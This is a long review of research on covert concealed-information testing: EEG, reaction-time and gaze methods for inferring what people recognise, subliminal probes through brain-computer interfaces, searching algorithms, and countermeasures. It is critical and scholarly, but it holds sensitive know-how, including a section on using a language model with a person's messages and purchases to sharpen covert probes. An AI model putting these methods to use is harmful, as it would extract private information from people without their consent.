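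The researchers trained a classifier on the counting task to detect each student's response to a number that mattered to them. They then used it to score the recordings that followed the Obama portrait, the blurred face, and ordinary frames with no hidden picture. For each student, the classifier's answer was whichever of the three had the highest average score. This was Obama for 18 students, the blurred face for five and the ordinary frames for four.

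If the classifier had been guessing, with a one-in-three chance of choosing Obama each time, the probability of 18 or more such choices out of 27 would be

Σ C(27, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(27−k), for k from 18 to 27,

which is about 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

A chance rate of one in three is slightly too low, though, because the Obama average came from 45 recordings and the blurred-face average from 135, and an average of fewer recordings varies more. Even if a student's brain responded identically to everything, the Obama average would be highest somewhat more than a third of the time, perhaps as often as 39%. At 39%, the probability of 18 or more is about 0.3%, so the result is still unlikely to be luck.

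### Recognition or a sharper picture?

The classifier found a difference between the brain's responses to the two pictures, but the pictures differed in more than familiarity. The Obama portrait was sharp and the other face was blurred. A sharp picture has more contrast and edges, which tend to produce a stronger visual response, and three of the classifier's eight electrodes sit over or near the visual areas at the back of the head. The portrait also appeared a third as often as the blurred face, and rare items tend to produce a larger P300. The portrait always appeared in the top right corner, while the blurred face moved between the other three, and the brain's response to a picture depends on where it falls in the visual field.

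Any of these differences could have led the classifier to choose Obama even for a person who had never heard of him. The experiment can't rule this out because it included no such person. Frank and colleagues picked Obama because every student at an American university would recognise him, so the correct answer was the same for everyone, and a program that always answered "Obama" would have been right 27 times out of 27. The experiment therefore provides no false-alarm rate, so it can't show how well the method separates people who know a face from people who don't.

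In a second analysis, reported in the 2013 version, the researchers trained the classifier on the first half of the film and tested it on the second half. This time it was right for 26 of the 27 students, which is good evidence that pictures shown for a single frame leave a trace in the EEG. But the classifier learned to tell one particular picture from another, so it could use any difference between them. When the researchers tested it on the counting task, it chose the number 1 only slightly more often than other numbers. They suggest that it had learned to detect the processing of faces rather than personal relevance.

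Frank and colleagues put more weight on the first analysis, because a classifier trained only on visible numbers could not have learned what the pictures looked like. This is a fair point, and the result suggests that the response to the portrait resembled the response to a counted number. But a rare or more noticeable picture can produce the same kind of response even if the viewer doesn't recognise the face.

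The claim that the pictures were subliminal is even weaker. After the film, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed anything odd. Seven said they had seen Obama, eight a face and three something, while five had noticed nothing. The researchers failed to record the other four answers properly. Of the 23 students whose answers are known, 18 had noticed something.

This should not be surprising, because the pictures had no masks after them and the students had 180 chances to notice one. Frank and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide each picture better by placing it just before a sudden change in the film, which would act as a mask.

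Even the results from the five students who noticed nothing can't settle the question. Frank and colleagues report in the 2017 version that the classifier was right for most of the students at every level of awareness, which means at least three of these five. With a one-in-three chance of being right for each student, that would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Asking students whether they had noticed anything odd was also a subjective test of awareness, and the researchers did not follow it with an objective one.

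The 2013 version also reports that the classifier can be more accurate if it gives no answer when its top two scores are close. With a strict threshold, it answered for only nine of the 27 students and was right for eight. But the researchers chose the threshold using the same students, and with so few answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 43%.

The paper's title also refers to "BCI devices", but the students wore a laboratory cap with 64 electrodes and conducting gel, and their signals were recorded at 1,024 samples a second. Frank and colleagues think consumer headsets would likely work, because the classifier used only eight electrodes, but say more experiments are needed to find out.

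The experiment shows that a brief picture hidden in a film can change the EEG enough for a program to detect it. It does not show that the program detected recognition, or that it worked on people who had not noticed the pictures.

### What later experiments add

While Frank and colleagues were working on their film, researchers at the University of Washington built Flappy Whale, a game in which company logos flickered on the screen while the player steered a whale around obstacles. WGBH's *Think Internet Data Mining Goes Too Far?* (2014) reported that the players wore a research-grade cap. *App Stores for the Brain* (Bonaci, Calo and Chizeck, 2014), a paper by members of the group on the security of brain-computer interfaces, lists the guilty knowledge test and subliminal images among the methods an attacker might use, and proposes filtering the brain signal before any app receives it.

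The game was not very subliminal either. In Motherboard's *How Hackers Could Get Inside Your Head With Brain Malware* (2016), a reporter who played it describes seeing the logos of Chase, Citibank and Wells Fargo appear repeatedly in the top right corner. But the university's own account, UW ECE's *Researcher Tamara Bonaci Describes the Next Frontier of Brain Hacking* (2017), says players were not consciously aware of the logos. Bonaci, one of the researchers, told the Motherboard reporter that preliminary findings showed the method could detect people's preferences, but the article gives no detection rate. The 2012 experiment had also used bank logos, which failed even when people could see them clearly.

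Quiles Pérez, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2021) tested the subliminal claim in *Breaching Subjects' Thoughts Privacy*. They knew of only one earlier experiment that had combined subliminal images with a BCI, by Frank and colleagues, and considered its methods unclear. Ten people wore an inexpensive headset with eight electrodes and watched five short series of pictures, mostly landscapes, with an occasional photograph of a person they knew of. These photographs appeared for 500 milliseconds in the first series, then for 250, 100, 50 and 10 milliseconds in the others.

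The researchers inspected the recording for a P300 after each photograph. They found one after 17 of the 30 photographs in the first series, and about 40% to 50% of the time in the next three. At 10 milliseconds, they found no clear P300 after any of the 30 photographs, though four recordings were doubtful. They concluded that they had no evidence that subliminal images affect the brain.

The experiment would probably have missed a small effect, so its result is not a good reason to rule out subliminal recognition. Each person saw only three photographs at 10 milliseconds, far fewer than the 20 to 40 showings that P300 tests normally use. The researchers also filtered out all activity below 5 hertz, which would have removed much of the P300, a slow wave with most of its energy at lower frequencies. Lange and colleagues, by contrast, kept everything above half a hertz.

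The experiment could not have demonstrated recognition in any case. The participants had seen the photographs beforehand and were counting them, so any P300 might reflect the counting. Faces also differ from landscapes in many ways besides familiarity.

Neither these experiments nor Rosenzweig and Bonneh's mock terrorism experiment with an eye tracker properly tests whether a program can subliminally probe an unsuspecting computer user. A proper test would use the same pictures for everyone, with each picture familiar to some people and unfamiliar to others, as in Pfister and colleagues' experiment with names. The researchers would show each picture equally often and in the same places, keep the purpose of the test from participants until the end, and then use an objective test to check what they could see. Frank and colleagues met only the requirement to keep the purpose secret. The 2024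 review by Xia and colleagues still reports their 20% reduction in uncertainty, but its description of the experiment does not mention how many students noticed the pictures.

Other researchers have done without probes. Xia and colleagues describe work by Neupane and others, who recorded people's EEG while they typed PINs and passwords and trained a classifier to identify the keys they pressed. The classifier did significantly better than guessing with both a consumer headset and a medical-grade one, and on a physical keyboard, an on-screen keyboard and a keypad like those on cash machines. The attacker has to collect EEG examples of each keystroke, but can use their own brain signals if the victim's are not available.

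Quiles Pérez and colleagues describe another study, in which Landau and others used recordings from people playing video games to infer aspects of their personality with 73% accuracy. Neither method depends on recognition, so neither is a concealed information test. But both are harder for the user to notice, because the program only has to collect recordings while people do what they were going to do anyway.

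According to UW ECE, there was no evidence as of February 2017 that anyone had carried out such an attack outside a laboratory.

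## What if the prober does not know the answer?

A standard concealed information test (CIT) checks whether someone recognizes an answer the examiner already has. A program built to find out which bank someone uses has no known answer to test, so it has to show several banks and infer the right one from the person's responses. This method is called a searching CIT.

Japanese police already use the concealed information test this way. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) gives the example of a missing woman. The examiner asks whether she is in City A, B, C, D or E, or in another city. If the responses to City C stand out, the police look there first. They can then check the result by searching, which a covert prober often could not do.

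Matsuda and colleagues tested how much accuracy falls when the prober does not know the answer by analysing the same recordings with and without that knowledge. Of 152 people, 80 had stolen a ring in a mock crime. Everyone went through a list of five accessories five times while sensors recorded their skin conductance, breathing, heart rate and pulse. When the researchers treated the ring as the known probe, the analysis was conclusive for 59% of people. Among those, it detected 94% of the thieves and cleared every innocent person. Without using that knowledge, the analysis was conclusive for 56%, and among those it detected 80% of the thieves and cleared 92% of the innocent. The researchers set the thresholds using these same people, so both sets of figures may be too high.

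The searching version does worse partly because it creates more opportunities for a false positive. Suppose a person who doesn't know the answer has a 5% probability of showing a significant response to any one item. The false positive risk is then 5% per question if the examiner knows the probe, but about 23% if the examiner would accept any of five items (1 − 0.95⁵, assuming the items are independent). A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more people who do know the answer.

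### Picking one item out of many

A simple model shows how the length of the list matters. Suppose that a person recognises exactly one of m candidates, and that the prober averages the responses to each candidate over many showings. Each average has a standard deviation of 1, and its expected value is d for the recognised candidate and 0 for the others. The prober picks the candidate with the largest average.

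If the right item's average turns out to be x, each wrong item falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all m − 1 of them do so with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Taking every possible value of x into account gives the probability of picking the right item:

P = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal curve. With two candidates, this reduces to Φ(d/√2), the formula that converts d into an AUC. For longer lists, Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give an approximation that is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. With eight candidates, it is P ≈ Φ((d − 1.346)/1.182).

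The d in this formula describes one person's responses relative to the noise in that person's averages, unlike the d in the meta-analyses, which compares groups of people. The two values in the table are illustrations.

| Candidates | Guessing | Weak response (d = 0.5) | Strong response (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 64% | 92% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 79% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 24% | 71% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 32% |

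A prober can increase d by showing each item more times, but d grows only with the square root of the number of showings. Raising d from 0.5 to 2 therefore takes 16 times as many showings, assuming the responses don't fade.

For the same reason, long lists take much longer to test. To be right 90% of the time, a prober needs a d of about 2.9 with eight candidates and about 3.9 with 100. Each item on the longer list needs nearly twice as many showings, and there are 12.5 times as many items, so the whole test takes about 23 times as long.

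### Planning an attack on Houston

Three years before their experiment with wearable cameras, Meixner and Rosenfeld tried to extract a plan that nobody had yet carried out. *A mock terrorism application of the P300-based concealed information test* reports their analysis of 24 students. Twelve read a briefing that cast them as terrorists, chose one of four types of bomb, one of four places in Houston and one of four dates in July, then wrote a letter to their superior describing the plan. The other 12 planned a holiday. Nobody told the students to memorise anything.

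All 24 then did three 25-minute blocks of the complex trial protocol, Rosenfeld's two-part button task, with electrodes on their scalps. One block showed six city names, including Houston. Another showed six types of attack, including a bomb, and the third showed six months, including July.

When the researchers used their knowledge of the plan, they identified all 12 planners from the P300 and wrongly flagged none of the holidaymakers. They then analysed the recordings as if they did not know the plan. In each block, the computer treated the word with the largest P300 as the suspected probe and compared it with the word with the second largest, drawing random samples of trials for both words 1,000 times. A planner's largest P300 should be clearly larger than the second largest, while a holidaymaker's two should be nearly equal.

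The researchers classified people as planners if the leading word beat the runner-up in at least 750 of the 1,000 samples, averaged over the three blocks. This identified 10 of the 12 planners and classified no holidaymakers as planners. To name a particular detail, they required 900 wins in a single block. This revealed 20 of the 30 details for the 10 identified planners.

The two groups' scores overlapped. The two missed planners scored 698 and 702, and the highest-scoring holidaymaker scored 706, so no cut-off could have caught all the planners without a false alarm. Meixner and Rosenfeld chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and acknowledge that police could not do this in a real case.

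The experiment made the search easier in other ways. The right word was always on the list, which had only six words. Before the test, the students circled any cities, months or types of attack that meant something to them, and the researchers replaced any irrelevant items they had circled. The researchers also left three students out of the analysis because Houston or July had personal significance for them, which would have made them hard to tell apart from terrorists in a covert test.

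### Searching with a keyboard

Reaction times would suit a covert search because any computer can record them. Koller (2022), in *Novel applications of response time-based memory detection*, describes a reaction-time test at an international airport. Thirty students collected two objects from a safe-deposit box, planning to smuggle one through security, while 30 others looked at goods in shops. Someone posing as an undercover police officer stopped each student before security and gave them a 23-minute test on a laptop. It covered eight details, including the number on the key and the departure gate. Each detail had four wrong alternatives, plus a target that required the answer "yes".

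With the correct details marked, reaction times separated smugglers from shoppers with an AUC of 0.91. Two search algorithms that did not use this information reached only 0.68 and 0.74. Koller also checked which of the five items had the longest average reaction time for each smuggler and each detail. It was the correct one in 120 of 240 cases, compared with the 48 expected from guessing, which corresponds to a d of about 1 in the model above.

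Koller then ran the algorithms on simulated data with the same average slowing but without incidental differences between the items, such as word length. The algorithms did better than they had on the airport data, which suggests that some of the wrong items slowed people down for reasons unrelated to the crime.

The reaction-time test also has a problem that brain and skin measures do not share. Kabata and Kawashima, in *An attempt to detect concealed information in a spatial cueing paradigm*, point out that its targets usually come from the same category as the other items. An examiner who doesn't know the answer might accidentally choose it as the target. The person would then press "yes" to the item they recognise, without the conflict that normally slows them down. Kabata and Kawashima tried to avoid this with a task in which the candidates appeared as cues and people responded to coloured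 boxes. An exploratory analysis of their first online experiment found a partial effect of recognition, but the second experiment did not replicate it.

A program can save time by dropping weak candidates during the test. In *A filtering response time concealed information test*, Lukács, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) tested 260 people with a fixed list of ten items, and another 260 with a design that removed an item as soon as it looked unlikely to be the right one. The second design took about 7 minutes instead of 17 and identified the probe at least as well.

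### When several people share a secret

A searching test works much better on a group that shares the answer. Breska, Ben-Shakhar and Gronau (2012), in *Algorithms for detecting concealed knowledge among groups*, reanalysed three earlier data sets as if they did not know the correct items. One type of algorithm averaged everyone's responses to each item and treated the items with the strongest average responses as the probes. It then scored each person on those items alone.

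The other type first calculated how closely each person's responses correlated with everyone else's, because people who know the same facts should respond strongly to the same items. A principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a set of correlations, then scored each person on how well they fitted the strongest shared pattern.

In most cases, both types were nearly as accurate as the standard test, as long as the sample included at least two people with the knowledge, and preferably five or more.

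In a follow-up experiment, Breska, Zaidenberg and colleagues (2014, *Psychophysiological detection of concealed information shared by groups*) had 115 people in 22 groups plan either a kidnapping or a bank robbery. Each group chose five details from lists of four options. The researchers then tested everyone individually on both crimes, so each person was a guilty suspect for one and an innocent suspect for the other. Using skin conductance and breathing, the algorithms did as well as the standard test when the groups were large. With small groups they did worse, but still better than chance.

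Groups can also help a prober search a long list in stages. Meixner and Rosenfeld had suggested finding the region of a planned attack, then narrowing it to smaller and smaller areas, but warned that one mistake would lead the examiner astray. Meijer, Bente and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting concealed information from groups using a dynamic questioning approach*, tried this with 20 groups of five students. Each group picked a European country, a city in it and a street in that city, with five options at each stage. The researchers measured the skin conductance of all five members at once and used the group's average response to choose the next question.

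The researchers found the right country for 19 groups, the right city for 13 of those and the right street for 7 of those 13. They settled on a wrong location for four groups and reached no decision for the other nine. When a question included the right answer, the method picked it 75% of the time. At that rate, it would pick three right answers in a row about 42% of the time, not far from the observed 35% (7 of 20 groups).

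The staged search reduces the number of items, since three questions with five options each can cover 125 streets with 15 items: five countries, five cities and five streets. However, each stage has to mean something to the person. Someone planning an attack in Lille has a reason to respond to "France", but a person whose PIN is 4729 probably has no special response to "a number between 4,000 and 5,000".

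Pooling worked because group members shared the answer but differed in most other ways. One person may respond to Marseille because of a holiday there, but the other four probably won't, so averaging reduces the holiday's effect. It also reduces random noise. In the 2013 experiment, the effect size for the country question rose from 1.12 for individuals to 2.70 for group averages.

A prober can't do this with a secret that only one person holds. Other people don't know the answer, so adding their responses would dilute the signal. If each person has a different answer, as with a PIN, pooling would mix different signals. The prober can only average repeated responses from the same person. Repetition reduces random noise, but not the effect of the holiday in Marseille, which influences that person's response every time.

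A prober might still be able to discover information shared by a company's employees or a family by pooling their responses. For example, a program with many users could show them the same candidate names for an unannounced product, and pooling could reveal the right one if enough of them knew it.

### How fast could a program learn something?

One correct choice among eight equally likely options gives 3 bits of information. In the microsaccade experiment with mock terrorists, such a choice took about 25 minutes of viewing, a rate of 0.12 bits a minute. At that rate, finding someone's birthday among 365 dates (8.5 bits) would take at least 71 minutes, and a four-digit PIN (13.3 bits) would take almost two hours. Both estimates assume that the prober never makes a mistake and can split the question into meaningful groups of eight.

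Mistakes reduce the information considerably. If the prober is right with probability P and the errors are spread evenly over the other options, the information gained is

I = log₂ m + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(m − 1)].

With eight candidates and a d of 2, P is 0.71 and the gain falls from 3 bits to 1.3. With a d of 0.5, it is only 0.07 bits. A longer list doesn't help a prober who keeps only the top item. With 100 candidates and a d of 2, the gain is about 1.2 bits, slightly less than with eight, and the test takes 12.5 times as long.

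These rates depend heavily on the method. The filtering test by Lukács and colleagues could gain at most 3.3 bits in seven minutes, or nearly 0.5 bits a minute. The birth-month test with a gaming headset gained about 1.5 bits in 90 seconds, but it asked a question on the screen and showed the answers clearly. Methods that hide the items are much slower so far, although a slow method could be enough for a program that people use for hours every day.

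### When the list is wrong

One of the items will always produce the largest response, even if none of them is correct. In the staged search, the researchers followed up the wrong city for two of the groups, so the right street was no longer among the options, and in both cases a wrong street passed the threshold. Their simulations suggest that a street would pass the threshold about 21% of the time in a group with nothing to recognise. Two cases are too few to show whether this happened by chance or because something made the wrong streets stand out.

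Thresholds reduce this risk, but they can't remove it without missing more correct answers. According to Kabata and Kawashima, the options in a searching question have to cover every plausible answer. That is easy for months but hard for names. The Japanese police use an option such as "another city" to cover what they haven't thought of, but a prober would learn very little from a response to "another name".

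For locations, a continuous display may replace the list. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) moved a dot across a map while recording skin conductance and breathing in 81 people, some of whom knew where a terrorist attack would take place. Only those who knew breathed less and showed a rise in skin conductance when the dot passed the target. The map still has to include the location, and the people who knew it also knew that they had something to hide, which matters particularly for breathing.

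An item that stands out for another reason is a bigger danger because the result can look convincing. Matsuda and colleagues give the example of a suspect who responds to "watch" because he bought one a few days earlier. In a standard test, this response usually hides the probe or makes the result unclear, but in a searching test, the examiner may conclude that the thief stole a watch. If the watch and the true item draw equally strong responses, the prober has at best an even chance of choosing correctly, and showing the items more times won't improve it.

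Japanese examiners deal with this by talking to the examinee. Before each question, they show them all the items, ask whether any cause concern, and replace those that do or drop the question. They often ask again afterwards. A covert prober cannot have these conversations.

A program with thousands of users could make up for part of the loss by showing the same candidates to people who don't know the answer, measuring how strongly each item affects them, and subtracting that from the target person's response. This would correct for striking words or bright pictures, which affect most people, but not for items that are personal to the target, such as a recent purchase or a sister's name.

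### Could a language model write better lists?

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, could use a person's messages, calendar or purchases to suggest possible answers. This is an inference from how the searching test works, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

A model with such data could make the true item more likely to appear on a short list, which matters because accuracy falls as lists get longer. It could also remove items that would stand out for an unrelated reason, which is part of what the Japanese examiner's interview does. For instance, if the model found a receipt for a watch, it could leave watches out.

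In that case, however, most of the information would come from the model. Suppose a prober wants the name of someone's doctor in a city with 2,000 doctors. The model would have to supply about 8 bits of information to narrow the list to eight names, and the test that follows could add no more than 3.

The prober could also combine the language model's estimates with the responses. Under the normal curves above, if one candidate's average response is one standard deviation larger than another's, the odds in its favour are multiplied by e^d, which is 7.4 when d is 2 and 1.6 when d is 0.5. Suppose the language model considers Dr Adams five times as likely as Dr Baker, but the response to Baker is one standard deviation larger. With a d of 2, Baker becomes the better guess, at odds of about 1.5 to 1. With a d of 0.5, Adams remains the better guess, at about 3 to 1.

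Personal data can also make the list worse. The wrong items have to look plausible to the prober but mean nothing to the person, and items taken from someone's own life usually mean something to them. If a program tries to find out which of eight colleagues a user is secretly dating, the user will recognise all eight names, and the response to the right one has to stand out against seven other familiar ones. The well-known bank logos in the gaming-headset experiment failed for the same reason. Replacing the other seven colleagues with strangers would restore the contrast, but the response would then show only that the user knows the remaining colleague, which the program could already infer from the staff directory.

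## Can people defeat the test, and what changes when they do not know about it?

People who understand the test can often defeat it by responding more strongly to the irrelevant items or less strongly to the probe. Researchers call anything a person does on purpose to hide recognition a countermeasure. Countermeasures are much less effective against the most resistant version of the test, though some people still beat it.

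Someone who doesn't know about the test has no reason to use a countermeasure, which is the clearest advantage of covert probing. But the prober can't tell the person to pay attention, sit still or wear the sensors properly.

### Making the irrelevant items matter

Simple distraction doesn't work well. *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2004) describes two studies in which counting backwards by sevens had little effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead taught people to give the irrelevant items a meaning, and so a larger P300, by secretly doing something whenever one appeared.

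Their first experiment had three groups of 11 students. Two groups committed a mock crime, such as stealing a ring from a desk drawer, and the third did not. Everyone then watched words appear on a screen about once every three seconds, for 0.3 seconds each. The words covered six details of the crime, with one probe, one target and four irrelevant items for each detail.

The researchers taught one of the guilty groups five secret acts: pressing the left index finger slightly harder against the leg, doing the same with the middle finger, wiggling the left big toe, wiggling the right big toe, and imagining a slap in the face from the experimenter. They paired each act with one category of item, so a person might wiggle the left big toe for every irrelevant piece of jewellery.

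The test detected nine of the 11 guilty students who used no countermeasures (82%), but only two of the 11 who did (18%). It also wrongly flagged one of the 11 innocent students. A gap as large as the one between the guilty groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. (The paper gives p = 0.08, which does not match its own counts.)

A second analysis of the same recordings tested whether the response to the probe was shaped more like the response to the target or to the irrelevant items. Countermeasures made no difference to its results, but it detected only six of the 11 students in each guilty group.

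The second experiment used one probe at a time and tested the same people over three weeks. The test detected 12 of 13 people in the first week and six of 12 in the second, when they used countermeasures. In the third week, without countermeasures, it still detected only seven of 12.

Reaction times did not reliably reveal who was using countermeasures. In the second week, the secret acts slowed people's answers to the irrelevant items so much that an examiner could have spotted every user. By the third week, their reaction times looked normal again, and many still beat the test. In the first experiment, at least five countermeasure users answered as fast as ordinary guilty students, and all five beat the test.

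Mertens and Allen (2008), in *The role of psychophysiology in forensic assessments*, tested the idea again with a mock crime in virtual reality. Knappe and colleagues report detection rates of 47% without countermeasures and 11%, 20% and 27% in three groups that used them. The test cleared all 16 innocent participants. Mertens and Allen concluded that a guilty result is probably right, but that an innocent result is not useful to an examiner.

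Countermeasures also affect the older bodily measures, though not equally. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) reviews earlier studies and reports that physical acts such as biting the tongue generally work better than mental ones. Skin conductance is more vulnerable than breathing or heart rate, and blinks and fixations are more vulnerable still. Guilty people in these studies still responded more strongly to the crime details than uninformed innocent people did.

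Most of those experiments told people which items to counter. Elaad and Zvi instead let 120 "guilty" students choose how often to use a countermeasure, which was answering "yes" to a neutral item. Students who scored higher on narcissism or rated themselves as better liars used it more often, but results conflicted on whether frequent use changed their bodily responses.

### A test designed to resist

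In the usual P300 test, people have to watch for targets while they may also be recognising the probe. Rosenfeld's group reasoned that watching for targets draws attention away from the probe and makes its P300 smaller. If the test separated the two, the response to the probe might be larger than the responses to irrelevant items, even when people use countermeasures to inflate those responses.

Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008) tested this design in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*. A name appeared in white for 0.3 seconds, and the person pressed a button that meant only "I saw it". After a dark interval of 1.1 to 1.55 seconds, the name reappeared in colour, and the person pressed one button for green and another for any other colour. Every 20 to 30 trials, the test stopped and the person had to say aloud the name they had just seen. Anyone who missed more than one of these checks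 failed.

The participants were 12 advanced students, and the probes were their mothers' first names, their surnames and their home towns. To help the students cheat, the researchers told them three to five days before the countermeasure session which irrelevant items to expect. They also assigned a secret act to each of these items, explained why the acts worked, and told the students to finish each act before pressing the button.

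The test still detected more than 90% of the students in all three weeks, with a false-alarm rate of 0 to 8% across this experiment and a replication. Countermeasures also slowed the "I saw it" response. Since that response requires no decision, a delay is a good clue that the person is doing something else.

Countermeasures make the protocol less accurate. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2012), reported in Knappe and colleagues' analysis, the test detected all 12 people who used no countermeasures, 92% of those who countered two irrelevant items, 83% of those who countered four and 71% of those who countered six. In a 2016 experiment by Lukács and others, detection fell from 93% to 80% with the older countermeasures and to 88% with new ones. Most of this evidence comes from people's own names and similar details, which are the easiest probes to detect.

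### How much do countermeasures cost?

Knappe and colleagues estimated the average cost with a meta-regression, which fits one equation to the results of many experiments. For mock crimes, their equation starts from an effect size of 1.30 for the original test without countermeasures. Countermeasures subtract 1.05, and the complex protocol subtracts a negligible 0.06. When a test combines the complex protocol with countermeasures, the equation adds back 1.11. This gives the following estimates:

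| Test, with a mock crime | Countermeasures | Effect size | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| Original | Yes | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Complex protocol | No | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Complex protocol | Yes | 1.30 | 0.82 |

On these estimates, countermeasures reduce the original test to little better than guessing and have no effect on the complex protocol. The result for the complex protocol is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.11 runs from 0.03 to 2.19, so the complex protocol may recover almost none of the loss. Only two sets of mock-crime results combine the complex protocol with countermeasures, and their effect sizes are 0.53 and 2.80, so their average is a poor guide to what another experiment would find.

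Knappe and colleagues' table also seems to contain an error. It lists one guilty group from the 2004 experiment under the complex protocol, which Rosenfeld's group did not publish until 2008. The guilty group had a large effect (2.28), so moving it to the original test would probably raise the estimate of how much countermeasures weaken that test.

The average effect was 1.35 with countermeasures and 1.67 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. This simple comparison hides how much the effect of countermeasures varies by protocol, because ten of the 15 sets of results with countermeasures used the complex protocol, the version they affected least.

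### Keeping a memory from coming to mind

A guilty person can also try not to remember the probe, without doing anything to the irrelevant items. Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, took this approach from memory research, in which people can learn to stop a reminder from bringing back an associated memory.

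Twenty-four people in Germany and 24 in England played a burglar on a computer. They searched rooms for 24 hidden objects, such as a gold watch, and spent at least 16 seconds on each. Then they saw words for two seconds each while the researchers recorded their brain activity. In one block, the test concerned a crime they had not committed. In another, they tried to remember everything they could about each stolen object. In the third, they had to read every word but keep all memories of the burglary out of their minds, without distracting themselves.

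Suppression significantly reduced the brain response linked to memory and let guilty people evade detection. In a separate check, people who had done the same burglary overwhelmingly said that the words involuntarily brought the objects to mind, so the words were strong reminders.

This trick is harder to detect than wiggling a toe. The person needs no secret act and does not have to know the irrelevant items in advance. Bergström and colleagues also had people press the button only after the word had disappeared, so reaction times would have revealed little.

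Rosenfeld, Ward and colleagues (2017) replied with *Instructions to Suppress Semantic Memory Enhances or has no effect on P300*. They tested 22 people with the complex protocol, once with instructions to suppress and once without. The instructions either had no effect on the P300 or made it larger.

The kind of memory may explain the conflict. The 2017 experiment tested semantic memory, the facts people know without recalling a particular occasion, whereas Bergström and colleagues' participants had to block memories of a recent event. People may be able to avoid reliving a burglary but unable to avoid recognising their own name. An experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weakening Memories of Crime through Deliberate Suppression* fits this explanation. Students stole a ring, and some then tried to keep the theft out of their minds during a brain-wave test. Suppression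 weakened the response to the word "ring". The tasks also differed, so the kind of memory may not be the whole explanation.

Brain scans are vulnerable too. Uncapher and colleagues (2015) scanned people as they first reported honestly whether they had studied a face and then tried to hide their memories. A classifier could tell old faces from new ones in the honest condition, but it became unreliable when people hid their memories, and its answers were sometimes reversed. Neuroscience News' *Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques* reports a later experiment with mental countermeasures, which are much harder for an examiner to spot than physical ones.

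### Controlling where the eyes go

People can control where they look, so gaze is an obvious target for countermeasures. In *Looking to Deceive*, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could hide recognition without advice on how.

Seventy-five psychology students were divided into three equal groups. The guilty group stole an envelope of cheques from a professor's office and tried to avoid detection. The informed innocent group memorised the details of the theft from a newspaper article with pictures and was told to respond naturally on the test. The innocent group read an article without those details.

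On each of 32 trials, the students read the start of a sentence, such as "From the professor's office, I stole", and then saw four pictures for five seconds. One picture completed the sentence correctly in half of the trials, and none did in the rest. The researchers compared each student's gaze in the two kinds of trial and trained four types of classifier to tell the groups apart.

| Groups compared | Best accuracy per person, using all gaze measures |
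|---|---|
| Innocent and informed innocent | 92% |
| Informed innocent and guilty | 88% |
| Innocent and guilty | 66% |

The informed innocent students looked at the relevant picture sooner and for longer. The guilty students knew the same details, but their gaze resembled that of students who knew nothing. The 66% in the last row was the best of four results, and the others were close to guessing. Its p-value of 0.023 missed the stricter threshold of 0.017 needed for three comparisons. With 25 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a small remaining difference, but one that small would be of little use to an examiner.

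The informed innocent group, whose members knew the details and had no reason to hide them, is the most relevant to a covert prober. They gave the clearest signal of any group. But they had just read a sentence on the screen that posed a question, and had been told that only one picture completed it. This gave them a reason to look for the answer, which someone browsing a web page would not have.

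### Does a very brief display prevent countermeasures?

Bowman and colleagues, who flash names at about seven or eight a second, argue that people can't counter items they don't see. Participants in the 2004 experiment had 0.3 seconds to read each word and nearly three more before the next one, which was plenty of time to identify an irrelevant item and wiggle the right toe. Speed should matter because a rapid stream leaves no time for this.

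Bowman's group tested the idea in 2014 by telling people to apply several countermeasures while lying about their first names. The method still worked under all of them. This supports the idea for a person's own name, in the laboratory that developed the method, but it is weaker evidence for less familiar probes.

Showing the names quickly would not block every strategy. In Bowman and colleagues' original test, students could spot their chosen fake name because they were looking for it. Someone who knew which irrelevant name the analyst was using for comparison could look for that name too, which would probably enlarge the response to it. A real suspect would first have to find out which name it was, but seeing it repeatedly might make that possible.

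Suppressing the probe would be harder, because the person would have to notice the name and block the memory within a few hundred milliseconds. Bergström and colleagues' participants had two seconds per word and knew what to expect, so their success is weak evidence that people could do the same in rapid streams.

The simplest countermeasure is to look away or let the screen blur. An announced test can detect this, because the person will miss the targets. A covert test without targets can't distinguish a person who doesn't recognise the probe from one who isn't looking.

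### What a prober gives up by hiding the test

Surprise helps a lot with the original P300 test, since countermeasures reduce its effect size by about 1.05. But people who have nothing to hide also tend to respond less to the probe, which may reduce the effect size just as much. In Verschuere and colleagues' experiment, the effect size was 1.74 for the deceivers and 1.11 for the truth-tellers. In the 2012 experiment by Rosenfeld, Hu and Pederson, it was 2.65 for the deception group and 1.19 for the comparison group.

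Keeping the test secret would therefore gain the prober about 1.05 against someone who would otherwise use countermeasures, but lose between 0.6 and 1.5 because the person isn't hiding anything. These figures are rough because the groups had only 10 to 18 people. With the complex protocol, the gain is smaller, perhaps close to zero. There is no gain against someone who would not have used countermeasures.

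Those experiments also kept people's attention on the screen. A covert prober can't use a target task unless it can disguise it. A game could do this quite easily, because the complex protocol's routine of tapping for each word and then sorting it by colour would pass for a simple reaction-time game. The words would be harder to disguise. In the 2008 experiment, the probe appeared in one trial out of five, and a player who kept seeing their mother's first name would probably wonder why.

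Movement is another problem. In the first 2004 experiment, the researchers excluded four of 39 students for blinking too much and two more for not following instructions, even though the students were sitting in a laboratory and knew that the electrodes were recording them. A person playing a game moves, talks and touches the headset, and nobody is there to put a loose electrode back.

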